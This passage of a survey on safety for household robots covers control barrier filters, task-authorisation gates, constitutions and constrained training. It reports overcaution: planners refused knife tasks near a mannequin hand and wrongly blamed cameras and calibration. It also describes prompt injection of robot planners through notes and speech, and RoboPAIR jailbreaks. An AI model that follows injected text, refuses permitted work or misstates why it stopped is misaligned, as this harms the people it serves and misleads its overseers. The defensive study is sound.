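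Even this rule depends on the heating system's dynamics, sensors and delays. Radiators keep warming a room after the boiler stops, so if they add another degree, the chip has to switch off the heating at 25 °C to keep the room from exceeding 26 °C. The lower limit works only if the heater is powerful enough for the coldest night. If the chip shares a temperature sensor with the learned schedule and that sensor sticks at 18 °C, both limits fail. A separate sensor for the chip costs little and removes this shared fault.

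The minimum and maximum temperatures prevent frozen pipes and extreme heat, but not waste. A thermostat that has learned to overheat the house because nobody touches the dial could keep the rooms at 25 °C all winter without reaching the maximum. Lowering the maximum would reduce the waste, but it could also prevent a resident who is ill from keeping the room as warm as they want.

### Correcting the command

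A Simplex backup takes over completely. Control barrier functions let the learned controller stay in charge and change its commands only as much as safety requires. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, start with a function h(x) of the machine's state x, such as its distance from a hazard. States with h(x) ≥ 0 are safe. A command u is acceptable if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

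where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the hazard, h may shrink quickly. At the boundary, where h = 0, it may not shrink at all, so a machine that starts in the safe set stays there. When the learned controller outputs a command u₀ that breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the command that minimises ‖u − u₀‖² among those that satisfy it. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a small processor can solve in milliseconds.

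For the vacuum, let h be the distance d to the edge minus a 2 cm margin for the delay, and let α(h) = 2h, in metres and seconds. Since h shrinks at the vacuum's speed, the condition becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.02). The learned controller can drive at 0.3 m/s until it is 17 cm from the stair. At 7 cm the filter allows 0.1 m/s, and at 2 cm it allows no forward motion. The vacuum slows smoothly and never has to brake harder than 0.6 m/s², which its wheels can manage. It can still turn or back away, because those commands don't reduce h.

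The proof assumes that the engineers' equations of motion are right, that the state is known exactly and that the motors can deliver the corrected command. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances the guarantee covers only a relaxed version of the safe set, so designers have to add a margin. Ames and colleagues note that the filter also steers a machine back after noise pushes it out of the safe set. This recovery helps when an arm has moved too close to a vase, but not when a vacuum has already started falling down the stairs.

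The delay between a command and its effect has to be handled separately. *Safety-Critical Control with Input Delay in Dynamic Environment* (2021) applies the filter to the state the machine is predicted to be in when the command takes effect. The guarantee depends on an accurate prediction, which is easy for a vacuum's own motion over 50 ms but much harder for a child's.

Jäger and colleagues chose Simplex partly because these filters have other weaknesses. Near the boundary, small changes in the state can switch the constraint on and off repeatedly, which shakes the machine and wears its motors. With several constraints and limited motor power, there may be no command that satisfies them all, so the designer has to decide in advance what the robot does in that case.

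### Shields for rules about steps

Some limits concern a sequence of distinct steps, such as entering a room or opening a door, and are hard to express as a distance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to improve a score, enforce such limits with shields. A shield is a program that blocks any action that might leave the controller unable to follow a written rule.

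The rules are often written in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must never be in the conference room while the room is busy. This is written □(busy ⇒ ¬inside), where □ means "always". To build a shield, engineers model the robot and its surroundings as a set of states with possible moves between them. They then compute W, the set of states from which the robot can keep the rule whatever happens next. The shield allows an action only if every state that might follow is in W.

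A shield can be very strict. Suppose a household robot must never be in the bathroom while a person is there. The robot can't stop someone from walking in while it cleans the sink, so no state inside the bathroom belongs to W, and the shield would bar the robot from the room permanently. The designer would have to weaken the rule, perhaps to "never enter while someone is inside, and leave if someone comes in".

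A shield needs a model that includes every way the surroundings can change, a sensor that correctly labels the room as occupied or empty, and a time step short enough that nothing important changes between the check and the action. Engineers can provide all this for a few rooms and doors, but a kitchen full of movable objects has too many states to list.

### Safety filters around VLA models

To protect the objects around an arm, a filter must first find them. In *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model uses the instruction and the camera image to identify the one object most likely to be in the way. A second network locates that object, and ordinary code fits an ellipsoid around it using points from depth cameras. The function h is the distance between that ellipsoid and another around the gripper. The filter then corrects each command from π0.5, a VLA model made by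 Physical Intelligence, in about a third of a millisecond.

To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 16 tasks. They placed an obstacle near the target or across the arm's path and ran 1,600 episodes. Two papers have since extended the approach. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) guards the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper and tracks the obstacle as it moves. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole arm and whatever it is holding, and computes h from a three-dimensional map of the free space. All three studies used π0.5 without retraining it to work with the filter.

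| Simulated test | Parts the filter guards | Episodes with a collision, without → with filter | Tasks completed, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Gripper | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Agarwal, still obstacles | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 83.4% → 27.0% | 60.0% → 60.3% |
| Agarwal, mostly moving obstacles | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
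| Wilkinson and colleagues | Whole arm and held object | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |

The filters prevent many collisions, and on average they don't stop the robot from working. Hu and colleagues observed that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which hides the target, so avoiding the collision can help the arm finish its task. The high collision rates without a filter come from scenes built to provoke collisions, so they are a poor guide to how often a robot would hit something in an ordinary kitchen. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because Wilkinson and colleagues changed the scoring and told their filter which object was the obstacle.

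A filter that prevents more collisions does not always let a robot complete more chores safely. When Wilkinson and colleagues reran the filter from *VLSA* under their own conditions, collisions occurred in 27.0% of episodes, against 8.8% with their own filter. Yet the two completed about the same share of tasks without a collision, 54.4% and 52.1%. Their stricter filter sometimes kept the arm away from an object that π0.5 was still directing it to pick up, which was safe but left the task unfinished.

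Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the system picks the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both the object and the gripper. In their tests, the arm still collided in almost a third of episodes. They attribute most of these collisions to perception and some to parts of the arm that the filter does not guard. Agarwal's results suggest that perception is not the only cause. In one test with a moving obstacle, collisions fell only from 22.4% to 18.4% when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and motion. Agarwal's filter leaves the elbow and upper arm unguarded and only approximates how the other parts move. If no command satisfies its constraints, it passes on the model's original command instead of using a fail-safe default.

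There is little evidence from physical arms. Agarwal ran 16 episodes with the filter and 16 without on a small tabletop arm, while a person carried a bottle or a box across its path. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 episodes with the filter and 11 without, and completed the task in 11 with the filter and 13 without. Hu et al. and Wilkinson et al. demonstrated their filters on real arms but reported no counts. The arm in *VLPSA* stood on a fixed base and relied on two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, more sensors than a household robot is likely to have.

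Researchers also disagree about how much of the model's output to filter at once. π0.5 outputs movements in batches. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) warns that correcting each movement separately can make the arm jitter, and filters the whole batch instead. Wilkinson and colleagues object that a filter acting only on batches responds too slowly when something enters the workspace. Their objection seems stronger near people, since a jittery arm is less dangerous than one that reacts late.

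The more serious difficulty is that these filters are not independent of learned models. A cap on motor current works whatever the cameras show, but a filter that protects a glass needs learned models to find the glass. In 6 of 624 episodes in one test, Agarwal's filter protected the wrong object because a vision-language model had named it incorrectly. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the VLA model's own attention to guide the filter, which reduces computation but makes the limit depend on the network it is supposed to restrain. These filters are useful additions, but they should not replace fixed limits on force and speed.

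### Harm without a collision

A robot can lower a phone into a sink full of water slowly, gently and without touching anything else. Its speed, force and temperature stay within their limits, and h stays positive. Critics conclude that physical limits miss much of what can go wrong in a home, where the harm often depends on what an object is. Ando agrees that existing robot standards alone don't solve this problem.

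Defenders reply that they claim protection only against hazards they can specify. A force cap that prevents a crushed hand is worth having even if the same robot ruins a phone. This is a good answer for force, speed and heat, where engineers can set a limit and measure against it. But it also means a "safe" robot is safe only from a particular list of hazards. In *VLSA*, for example, the only hazard listed is a collision between the gripper and a single obstacle.

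Some researchers are trying to lengthen the list with learned filters, which are models trained on examples labelled safe or failed to predict harms, such as spilling, that have no convenient formula. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows an earlier filter of this kind that kept a bag from spilling but also stopped the robot from lifting it. The paper proposes a training method that makes the filter's warning more gradual, so it can correct a movement before the last moment. Even if this works well, the filter is still a learned model, so engineers cannot verify it as they would a temperature switch.

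## Checking each action against the task the user authorised

A robot that is putting mugs in the dishwasher can pick up the car keys beside them without exceeding any limit on speed, force or heat. Platform permissions don't prevent this either, because the robot must be allowed to use its arm to move the mugs. The action is wrong only because the owner did not ask for it. Supporters of a task gate therefore want the request to set the limits. The model may propose any action, but the gate passes on only those the task allows, and only until the task is finished.

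Checking each action against the authorised task applies least privilege to a single chore instead of a whole device, so a home robot would need a new permission list for every request. Two designs from autumn 2026 produce that list differently. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) has the user sign a structured description of the task, and ordinary code checks each action against it. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the request and the camera images to a second trained model, which judges whether the action is acceptable.

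### A signed description of the task

Chepuri and Srivastava assume that an attacker completely controls the planner, so their gate ignores the planner's explanations and examines only the proposed action. They want to stop robots from taking physically harmless but unauthorised actions, such as delivering a parcel to the wrong room.

The user makes a request in ordinary words, and a program called the mission compiler turns it into a form with fixed fields. The compiler may use a language model to fill in the form, but ordinary code checks that the fields are complete and valid. If the user asks for a package to go to "the office" and the building has two, the compiler must ask which one. The user must confirm the completed form, then signs it with a cryptographic key, which lets the gate detect any later change.

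For the mugs, the signed form might look like this.

| Field | Signed value | What the gate would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | The household's own robot | The same form sent to a neighbour's robot |
| Actions | Drive, open, grasp, place | Recording video |
| Objects | Mugs on the kitchen table, the dishwasher | Picking up the car keys |
| Places | Kitchen | Entering the bedroom |
| Limits | Grip force up to 15 newtons | Squeezing harder |
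| Condition | Dishwasher not running | Opening it in mid-cycle |
| Expiry | 30 minutes after signing | Finishing the job that evening |

Chepuri and Srivastava give an exact definition of an authorised action. Let M be the signed mission, s the state of the robot and its surroundings, and t the time. The mission determines a set Π_M(s, t) of permitted actions, and the action a counts as authorised when

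a ∈ Π_M(s, t).

The set changes as the chore proceeds. While the dishwasher is running, the set does not contain "open the dishwasher". That action is added when the cycle ends, and after 30 minutes the set is empty. A sequence of actions counts as authorised if every action was in the set when the robot began it. Because the state can include what the robot has already done, a mission can also restrict some sequences, for example by letting the robot open the front door once but not twice. No check on single actions can guarantee that the robot will eventually finish the chore.

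Physical safety is a separate condition, S(s, a) = 1, which a second gate checks. The robot acts only if both gates approve.

For each proposed action, the authorisation gate verifies the signature, the expiry time and the robot's identity. It also checks a register to confirm that the mission has not been completed or revoked, then checks that the action is in the permitted set. Risky actions may need a second person's signature. If any check fails, or the gate crashes, the robot does not act. A few emergency actions, such as stopping or releasing a dangerous grip, have standing permission under a separate policy.

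### Where each piece of information came from

AuthGuard-R labels every value with its source so that a prompt injection cannot change the mission. The possible labels are operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieval (a document the robot looked up), memory and model. For each field of the mission, the policy lists the sources that may change it. Only an operator or a supervisor may change the destination, the object or the permission to record, and they must sign a new version of the mission to do so.

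Chepuri and Srivastava illustrate this with a hospital robot that has a signed mission to take medicine to nurse station 101. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying that the station is closed and that packages should go to station 103. The planner proposes a safe route to 103. The gate rejects the action because the destination differs from the signed one and came from the camera. The robot can then stop or ask for a new mission.

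The label records only where a value came from, so even if the notice is genuine, the medicine waits until somebody signs for station 103. At home, the owner might stick a note on the dishwasher saying it leaks. The robot could report the note but could not decide to use the sink instead. That delay seems worth accepting to protect a destination or a camera permission.

Speech is more awkward to handle because the owner, a visiting child and the television all reach the robot through the same microphones. AuthGuard-R treats speech in the surroundings as untrusted by default. An owner who wanted to change the task aloud would have to confirm the change on a phone, or the robot would need a reliable way to recognise the owner's voice.

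### What 109 rejections measure

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote eleven unauthorised and seven legitimate actions by hand. They designed the unauthorised actions to be physically safe, so a safety gate alone accepted all eleven. With the authorisation gate added, the system rejected all eleven and accepted the seven legitimate actions.

They then tested two small language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In each of 240 trials, the planner received a task and text from an untrusted source, such as a printed note or a speech transcript, meant to change the task. In half the trials, a second copy of the model adapted the text to the planner's earlier answers. The planners followed the injected change in 109 trials, 23 of Claude's 120 and 86 of Qwen's 120. The gate rejected all 109 resulting actions.

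The planners' behaviour is more informative than the gate's rejections, because each of the 109 actions differed from the signed mission in a field that the gate compares, and correctly written code had to reject them all. The trials do show that the code worked, and that it worked equally well with a planner that followed injected text about a fifth of the time and one that followed it in most trials. They show little about how often the gate would block legitimate actions. The gate accepted all seven that it was given, but this is consistent with a true rejection rate of up to 35% at the 95% confidence level.

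In an early run, the gate also accepted an action it should have stopped. The planner proposed returning to base, which the mission should have allowed only when the battery was low, but the signed form lacked that condition. When Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. A real owner would probably discover such an omission only after the robot had acted.

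The proofs have the same limitation. They show that an attacker must forge a signature or find two missions with the same digital fingerprint to get an unauthorised action past the gate, and both are practically impossible. But the proofs assume that the code tests the permitted set correctly, that actions have the effects the form describes, and that the robot reports its location correctly. If it reports room 101 while standing in room 103, the gate may approve an action in the wrong room. The trials used symbolic actions, so no robot moved. Chepuri and Srivastava call the results preliminary and have not yet tested the gate in a simulator or with ROS 2.

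Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, includes uncertainty about the robot's state in the condition for approval. Or, who heads the company STATE16, describes each constraint k by a function c_k(a, s) that is zero or negative when the action satisfies it. If U is the set of states that the robot might be in, given its sensor readings, a cautious gate approves an action only when

max c_k(a, s) ≤ 0, over all s in U and all k.

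For example, a robot that knows its position only to within half a metre would have to stay at least half a metre inside the kitchen's boundary to obey a kitchen-only mission. This rule would keep a robot with poor sensors standing still much of the time. The condition comes from a literature review by Or, who does not test it on a robot.

### General-purpose models at the controls

In autumn 2026, researchers began connecting general-purpose models directly to robot arms that the models had not been trained on. Zhu and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed many more tasks than the VLA model π0.5 in a simulated benchmark run by NVIDIA, although each call took about 285 times as long. In another early test, Astra was good at putting a block in a bowl but poor at fitting a puzzle piece. These models have plenty of general knowledge about phones and water, but they don't always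 apply it when they control an arm.

To measure how often this causes trouble, Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. Some requests are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. Others are safe requests with a hazard on the direct route, such as a laptop between a cup and its coaster. Some hazards appear during the task, as when a cat jumps into a laundry basket just as the robot is about to drop a dumbbell into it. The benchmark also includes notes with injected instructions, and tasks in which the robot has to remember something, such as an allergy the user mentioned earlier.

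People judged the outcome of every run in RoboRisk. They counted a run as harmful if damage occurred or would probably have occurred without intervention, so carrying a knife over someone's hand counts even if the knife never falls. In some tasks, trying to grasp the dangerous object was enough for a run to count as harmful. RoboRisk's harm rates are therefore higher than the rates of actual damage.

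Without LEASH, the share of runs that caused harm ranged from 9.06% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 76.92% (10 of 13 runs) for Grok 4.7 on the physical arm. Zhu and colleagues chose scenes that contain a hazard or an attack, so these figures are not estimates of how often a robot would cause harm in ordinary use.

The researchers also tested two commercial services that control robots over the internet, using 13 adapted simulated tasks. The Dream API caused no harm but completed only 28% of runs safely. PokeBot's RoboAPI caused harm in 59% of runs and completed none safely. The researchers could not add gates to either service, because both returned only movements and did not allow changes to their surrounding software. A household that rents its robot's controller this way may also be unable to add a task gate.

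### Three judgements from camera images

LEASH surrounds the planner with three gates. The request gate examines the user's request together with the current camera images, and can end the task immediately. The action gate reviews each proposed action before the arm moves. The commit gate checks again just before an operation that may be irreversible, which so far means opening the gripper or pouring. This last check is needed because a basket that was empty when the arm set off may have a hand in it when the arm arrives.

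At each gate, a model called Jev returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The gate approves if the score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 for requests and actions and 0.3 for irreversible operations, so the last check before the robot lets go is the least strict. Each approval covers only the item under review, so the planner never has standing permission to move the arm. If the action gate or the commit gate refuses, the planner must propose something else or give up.

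A guard needs images as well as text because a request to put "the item on the left" into water is dangerous only if the item is something like a phone, and the text doesn't identify the item.

The planner and the gates share a written policy of 13 safety rules. One keeps electrical devices out of liquids, and another requires the models to treat text in the scene as evidence, not as an instruction. The user's approval cannot override the hard rules. LEASH therefore mostly checks whether an action is safe, while AuthGuard-R's gate checks whether the user authorised it. If a user signed a mission to put a phone in water, the authorisation gate would accept it, and LEASH might accept a harmless delivery to the wrong room.

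| Planner in RoboRisk | Runs with harm, without → with LEASH | Runs completed safely, without → with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, simulated | 11.23% → 0.00% | 78.99% → 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, simulated | 18.48% → 1.45% | 72.10% → 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, simulated | 9.06% → 5.80% | 75.00% → 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna, simulated | 61.23% → 12.68% | 23.19% → 51.09% |
| GPT-6 Astra, physical | 2 of 13 → 0 of 13 | 9 of 13 → 11 of 13 |
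| GPT-6.1 Sol, physical | 5 of 13 → 0 of 13 | 6 of 13 → 11 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, physical | 3 of 13 → 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 → 11 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, physical | 2 of 13 → 0 of 13 | 8 of 13 → 11 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7, physical | 10 of 13 → 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 → 7 of 13 |

### How much the gates contribute

Harm fell for every planner, but the gates may not account for most of the reduction, because the planners in the LEASH runs also received safety rules that the baseline planners did not. Zhu and colleagues considered a full test of each part too expensive and studied the logs instead. In simulation, Jev's request gate blocked only about half of the unsafe requests, and Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest themselves. The request gate was 81.20% accurate, but a gate that approved everything would score 62%, because 73 of the 117 requests in the simulated tasks are acceptable.

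With Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as planners, more than 99.9% of the actions and operations that the gates approved were safe. These planners rarely proposed anything dangerous, so the gates had few chances to approve something unsafe. At least 25 unsafe actions got past the action gate with GPT-6 Luna as the planner, and 13 did with Gemini 4 Argon. When something unexpected happened during a task, Gemini caused harm in 9 of 45 runs with LEASH and 8 of 45 without it.

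Some of the remaining harm came from clumsy movement. Luna collided with people in simulation, and Grok 4.7 struck the table and a camera with the physical arm. A model that judges a proposal from images taken before the movement is unlikely to prevent such collisions, and a cap on force would help more. Zhu and colleagues advise against using Luna or Grok 4.7 on physical robots. A task gate is supposed to protect the household even when the planner is bad, but LEASH does so only in part.

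The logs cannot show how often the gates refused a safe action, because a refused action has no outcome to judge. The gates may have refused some in the simulated memory tasks, though. Astra caused no harm there with or without LEASH, but its safe completions fell from 67% to 49% when LEASH was on.

For Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol in simulation, the average run lasted 249 seconds with LEASH and 245 without, an increase of 1.66%. Each check takes 1.5 to 2 seconds and a task can need ten or more, so the checks alone probably take at least 15 seconds. Chance may explain why the total rose by only four seconds, as the confidence intervals overlap. These pauses matter little for a robot that takes four minutes to move a cup, but they would seriously slow one that moves at a human pace. The gates also cost about half a cent per run.

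### Thirteen runs without harm

With LEASH, four of the five planners on the physical arm caused no harm in 13 runs. A robot with a 20% chance of causing harm in each run would still have a 0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5% chance of completing 13 runs without harm. At 95% confidence, the result rules out only harm rates above about 21%.

Astra's 276 harmless runs in simulation would give a much lower limit of about 1% if the runs were fully independent, but each of the 92 tasks ran three times. If the three runs of a task always ended alike, the limit would be about 3%. Both limits apply only to scenes like those in RoboRisk.

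Two of the physical tasks also show how a robot can avoid harm by doing nothing. One required moving a cleaver around a mannequin's hand, and the other required bringing a small knife to the hand. None of the four planners completed either task, with or without LEASH. They declined before moving the arm when LEASH was absent, while a few lifted the arm and then stopped when it was present. Yet in comparable simulated tasks without LEASH, Astra had succeeded safely in 30 of 36 runs.

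When Zhu and colleagues replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models began at once. The models' output had attributed the earlier hesitation to the cameras and calibration, but neither had changed. The researchers suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious near people. If so, the caution comes from the planner, not the gates. It prevents cuts, but a robot that stops near a hand is of little use to someone who needs help cooking.

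### Rules from a model, checks by code

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) describes RoboGuard, which combines the two approaches. A language model applies safety rules to the robot's surroundings and expresses them as temporal logic formulas. Conventional software then checks the planner's steps against the formulas and repairs any plan that breaks one. In a particular house, a general rule about protecting children might become □¬(in nursery ∧ holding kettle), meaning that the robot must never be in the nursery while holding the kettle.

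*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. RoboGuard's formulas protect only against hazards that the language model included. But a person can read them and notice that a hazard is missing, which is impossible with only a safety score.

RoboGuard reviews a plan before the robot starts, whereas Qin and colleagues want supervision to continue while the robot moves. In their framework, every skill has a written record of the permissions it needs, its risk level and how to undo it. A gate can allow a request, deny it, refer it to a person or modify it, for example by lowering the speed in a room with people. A second program, the watcher, then follows the movement and can pause, stop or reverse it.

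In 1,000 simulated trials, the framework blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, compared with 59.5% for fixed rules that ignored context. An imitation of RoboGuard also blocked 96.2%, because Qin and colleagues gave it the same initial checks. They also injected violations during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The watcher detected 61.3% of all violations but only 24.8% of those involving a person.

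These figures are almost no evidence of how well a real watcher would work. The simulation decides at random whether the watcher notices a violation, with a probability that Qin and colleagues chose for each environment. Their settings averaged 60%, so a result near 61% was nearly inevitable. When they raised the setting from 0 to 1, detection rose from 0% to 96.4%. The argument for a watcher is that a check before the movement comes too early in situations such as the hand in the basket.

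### What each kind of gate needs

AuthGuard-R always returns the same decision for the same mission, action, state and time. An owner can read the signed form beforehand and see that the bedroom is not on it, and an engineer can find out afterwards which field caused a rejection. The design suits hospitals, which number their rooms and label their packages. But for "organize the entryway", listing every coat, letter and shoe would take the owner longer than tidying up. A broad entry such as "anything in the entryway" is quick to sign, but the gate would then let the robot put unread letters in the recycling. Like any permission about objects, the form also relies on a vision model when used at home, for example to tell a mug from a small vase.

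A learned gate can work with the request as the owner phrased it and may detect a hazard that nobody listed, but its decisions depend on the reviewing model. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Jev with OpenAI's Decisions API, the request gate blocked about 20% of unsafe requests, down from 52%. Astra still caused no harm in the tasks with injected instructions, but the share it completed safely fell from 100% to 69%. A manufacturer that updates the reviewing model could change the gate in the same way without changing the rules. The reviewer also sees the same notes and screens as the planner, so text in the room could mislead both.

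Both designs need a planner that announces its steps, because neither gate can interpret a VLA model's joint positions. During a long movement, LEASH checks only gripper openings and pouring. Qin and colleagues concede that a model without separate skills would instead need motion limits on speed and workspace.

A household could use both kinds of gate. AuthGuard-R already requires approval from a separate safety gate, and a learned reviewer could fill that role. If every action needs both approvals, a mistake by the reviewer can block a harmless action or allow a hazardous one, but it cannot send the robot into a room that the owner left out of the signed mission. That protection would disappear if the reviewer could also extend the mission on its own, because a note on the fridge could then change the robot's destination.

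## The case for training the controller to stay within its task

A signed mission blocks only the actions its fields exclude, and a learned reviewer has to judge each step from outside the controller. Some researchers would rather train the controller itself to make these judgements. They argue that harm in a home depends mostly on what things are and who is nearby, and that nobody can list every case. For example, according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, calls such constraints "innumerable".

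A home with 200 movable objects and 50 places to put them has 10,000 possible pairings of object and place, before accounting for who is in the room or what is switched on. People don't need a list of the safe ones because they know what stoves and toys are. A model trained on huge amounts of text and images has learned much of this knowledge, so advocates of trained restraint want to train the controller to act on it.

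The controller is also well placed to use that knowledge. No task gate can interpret a VLA model's joint positions, but the model could learn not to output harmful ones. If the controller rarely proposes bad actions, the household depends less on the gates to catch them.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) makes this last argument about software agents, whose gates are known to let through some actions they should block. It cites Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests. Anthropic then let a classifier make many of these decisions, and the classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions in a test set of 52.

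Training the controller to stay within its task matters mainly for robots with hands. It matters much less for a thermostat, because two fixed temperature limits already prevent the worst outcomes.

### Rules in plain language

One method is to write a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that developers place in the model's prompt before the request. The safety policy in LEASH, from Zhu and colleagues, is a short constitution. Placing rules in the prompt is instruction, not training, and it works only if the model has been trained to follow written rules. Developers can also use a constitution in training, by having a model criticise and revise its own answers and then learn from the revisions.

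Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated the rules from images of dangerous scenes. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator added it to the photograph. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules against the bad ones, including a rule that forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being.

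Such rules have gaps, so a language model looks for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amends the rule, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations. For example, Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would stop a robot surgeon from operating. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark to test the constitutions. A model reads a situation and an instruction, often with an image, and answers whether the instruction is undesirable. Some questions come from injury reports that US hospitals collected in 2023. Amending one generated constitution raised its agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best generated constitution reached 84.3%, more than any human-written one. Even with that constitution, the model disagreed with people on about one question in six, but some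 of these disagreements may be matters of taste because the benchmark covers preferences as well as dangers.

The benchmark tests only answers. A planner may correctly answer that a toy doesn't belong on the stove, and the VLA model that moves the arm may still put it there.

An owner can read a constitution and strike out a rule, which nobody can do with a network's weights. But Sermanet and colleagues warn that a constitution is not enough on its own, since an attacker who controls the camera feed can defeat it. They propose, but have not built, a physically independent "safety brain" that checks every instruction on its way to the robot's body. That would be a task gate, so their paper supports gates as much as it supports training.

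They also used examples from RoboPAIR, an attack that Robey and colleagues published in 2024, as part of a line of work showing that carefully worded requests could get past the safety training of language models in commercial robots. With one amended constitution, the model judged all the RoboPAIR examples correctly. But these were fixed examples from an earlier attack, so the result doesn't show how the constitution would hold up against someone who had read it.

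A second version of the benchmark, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), adds video and questions about a particular robot's physical limits. Small, fast models that could run on a robot generally scored lower than large ones. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, notes that models also did worse with video than with text. Both findings are a problem for household robots, which have to react quickly to video from their cameras.

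Google DeepMind released the planner Gemini Robotics ER 2 in July 2026. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed work once the area was clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether such a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for help when unsure.

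Parada calls ER 2 Google DeepMind's safest robotics model. But in the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the company tells users not to rely on its robotics models for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage. Taken literally, this excludes household tasks such as carrying a kettle.

### A budget for harm

Developers can also train the VLA model itself, by scoring the damage it does as well as its success. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, first write down the safety requirements, then look for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, train the model on them and test the result. The training uses constrained reinforcement learning. If J_R(π) is the expected reward of a policy π and J_C(π) is the expected cost of its safety violations, the aim is to

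maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b,

where b is a budget for harm. In practice, algorithms of this type usually turn the constraint into a penalty and maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b). They raise the weight λ while the policy is over budget and lower it when the policy is under.

The budget limits only an average. Suppose each broken glass counts as 1 and b = 0.05 per chore. A robot that breaks one glass every 20 chores stays within the budget, and so does one that breaks nothing in 99 chores and then five glasses in the hundredth.

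*SafeVLA* reportedly cut the cost of violations by 83.58% and raised task performance by 3.85% in tasks where a robot moves around and handles objects. That is a large improvement, but about a sixth of the cost remained. Hu and colleagues, who built the filter in *VLSA*, criticize this kind of training for making safety a soft objective, with nothing to enforce the boundary once the robot is running.

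*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid constantly trading reward against safety cost. A second network learns to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. Training rewards progress on the task while the robot can do so, and rewards recovery when it is close to losing that ability. The paper reports a 57% lower safety cost on average and a success rate 13 percentage points above SafeVLA's.

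Like the Simplex architecture, this approach depends on knowing the states from which a machine can recover. But in *ShieldVLA* a network estimates those states from examples that a vision-language model has scored, so there is no comparable proof that the robot will stay safe.

### Policies that never learned to wait

The simplest restraint is to do nothing until asked. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six checkpoints (saved versions of trained models) from five model families for this restraint. They used a simulated kitchen where a robot arm could do ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove. Each checkpoint started from the same 200 object arrangements, and the researchers changed only the instruction. They counted the arm as holding still if it moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed no task.

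When the instruction was empty, every checkpoint moved in every episode. Five of the six completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes, with π0.5 having the highest rate. The sixth, SmolVLA, completed a task in only 2.5% of episodes, but its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200.

Jang and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. A VLA model learns by imitating demonstrations, and each demonstration starts with an instruction and ends when the task is done. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still. The data therefore contain no examples where the right response is to wait, so the model produces a movement for every input.

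The instruction does affect which task the model performs. When the researchers gave two checkpoints of NVIDIA's GR00T model the instruction for a different task in the same kitchen, the checkpoints completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. But they also moved every time they received an impossible instruction, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. A home robot could easily get such an instruction if its speech recogniser misheard the owner or picked up a sentence from the television.

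Standard tests miss this behaviour because they record only whether the robot completed the intended task. With an empty instruction, one GR00T checkpoint scored only 6.5% by that measure, although it completed one of the ten tasks in 63% of the episodes.

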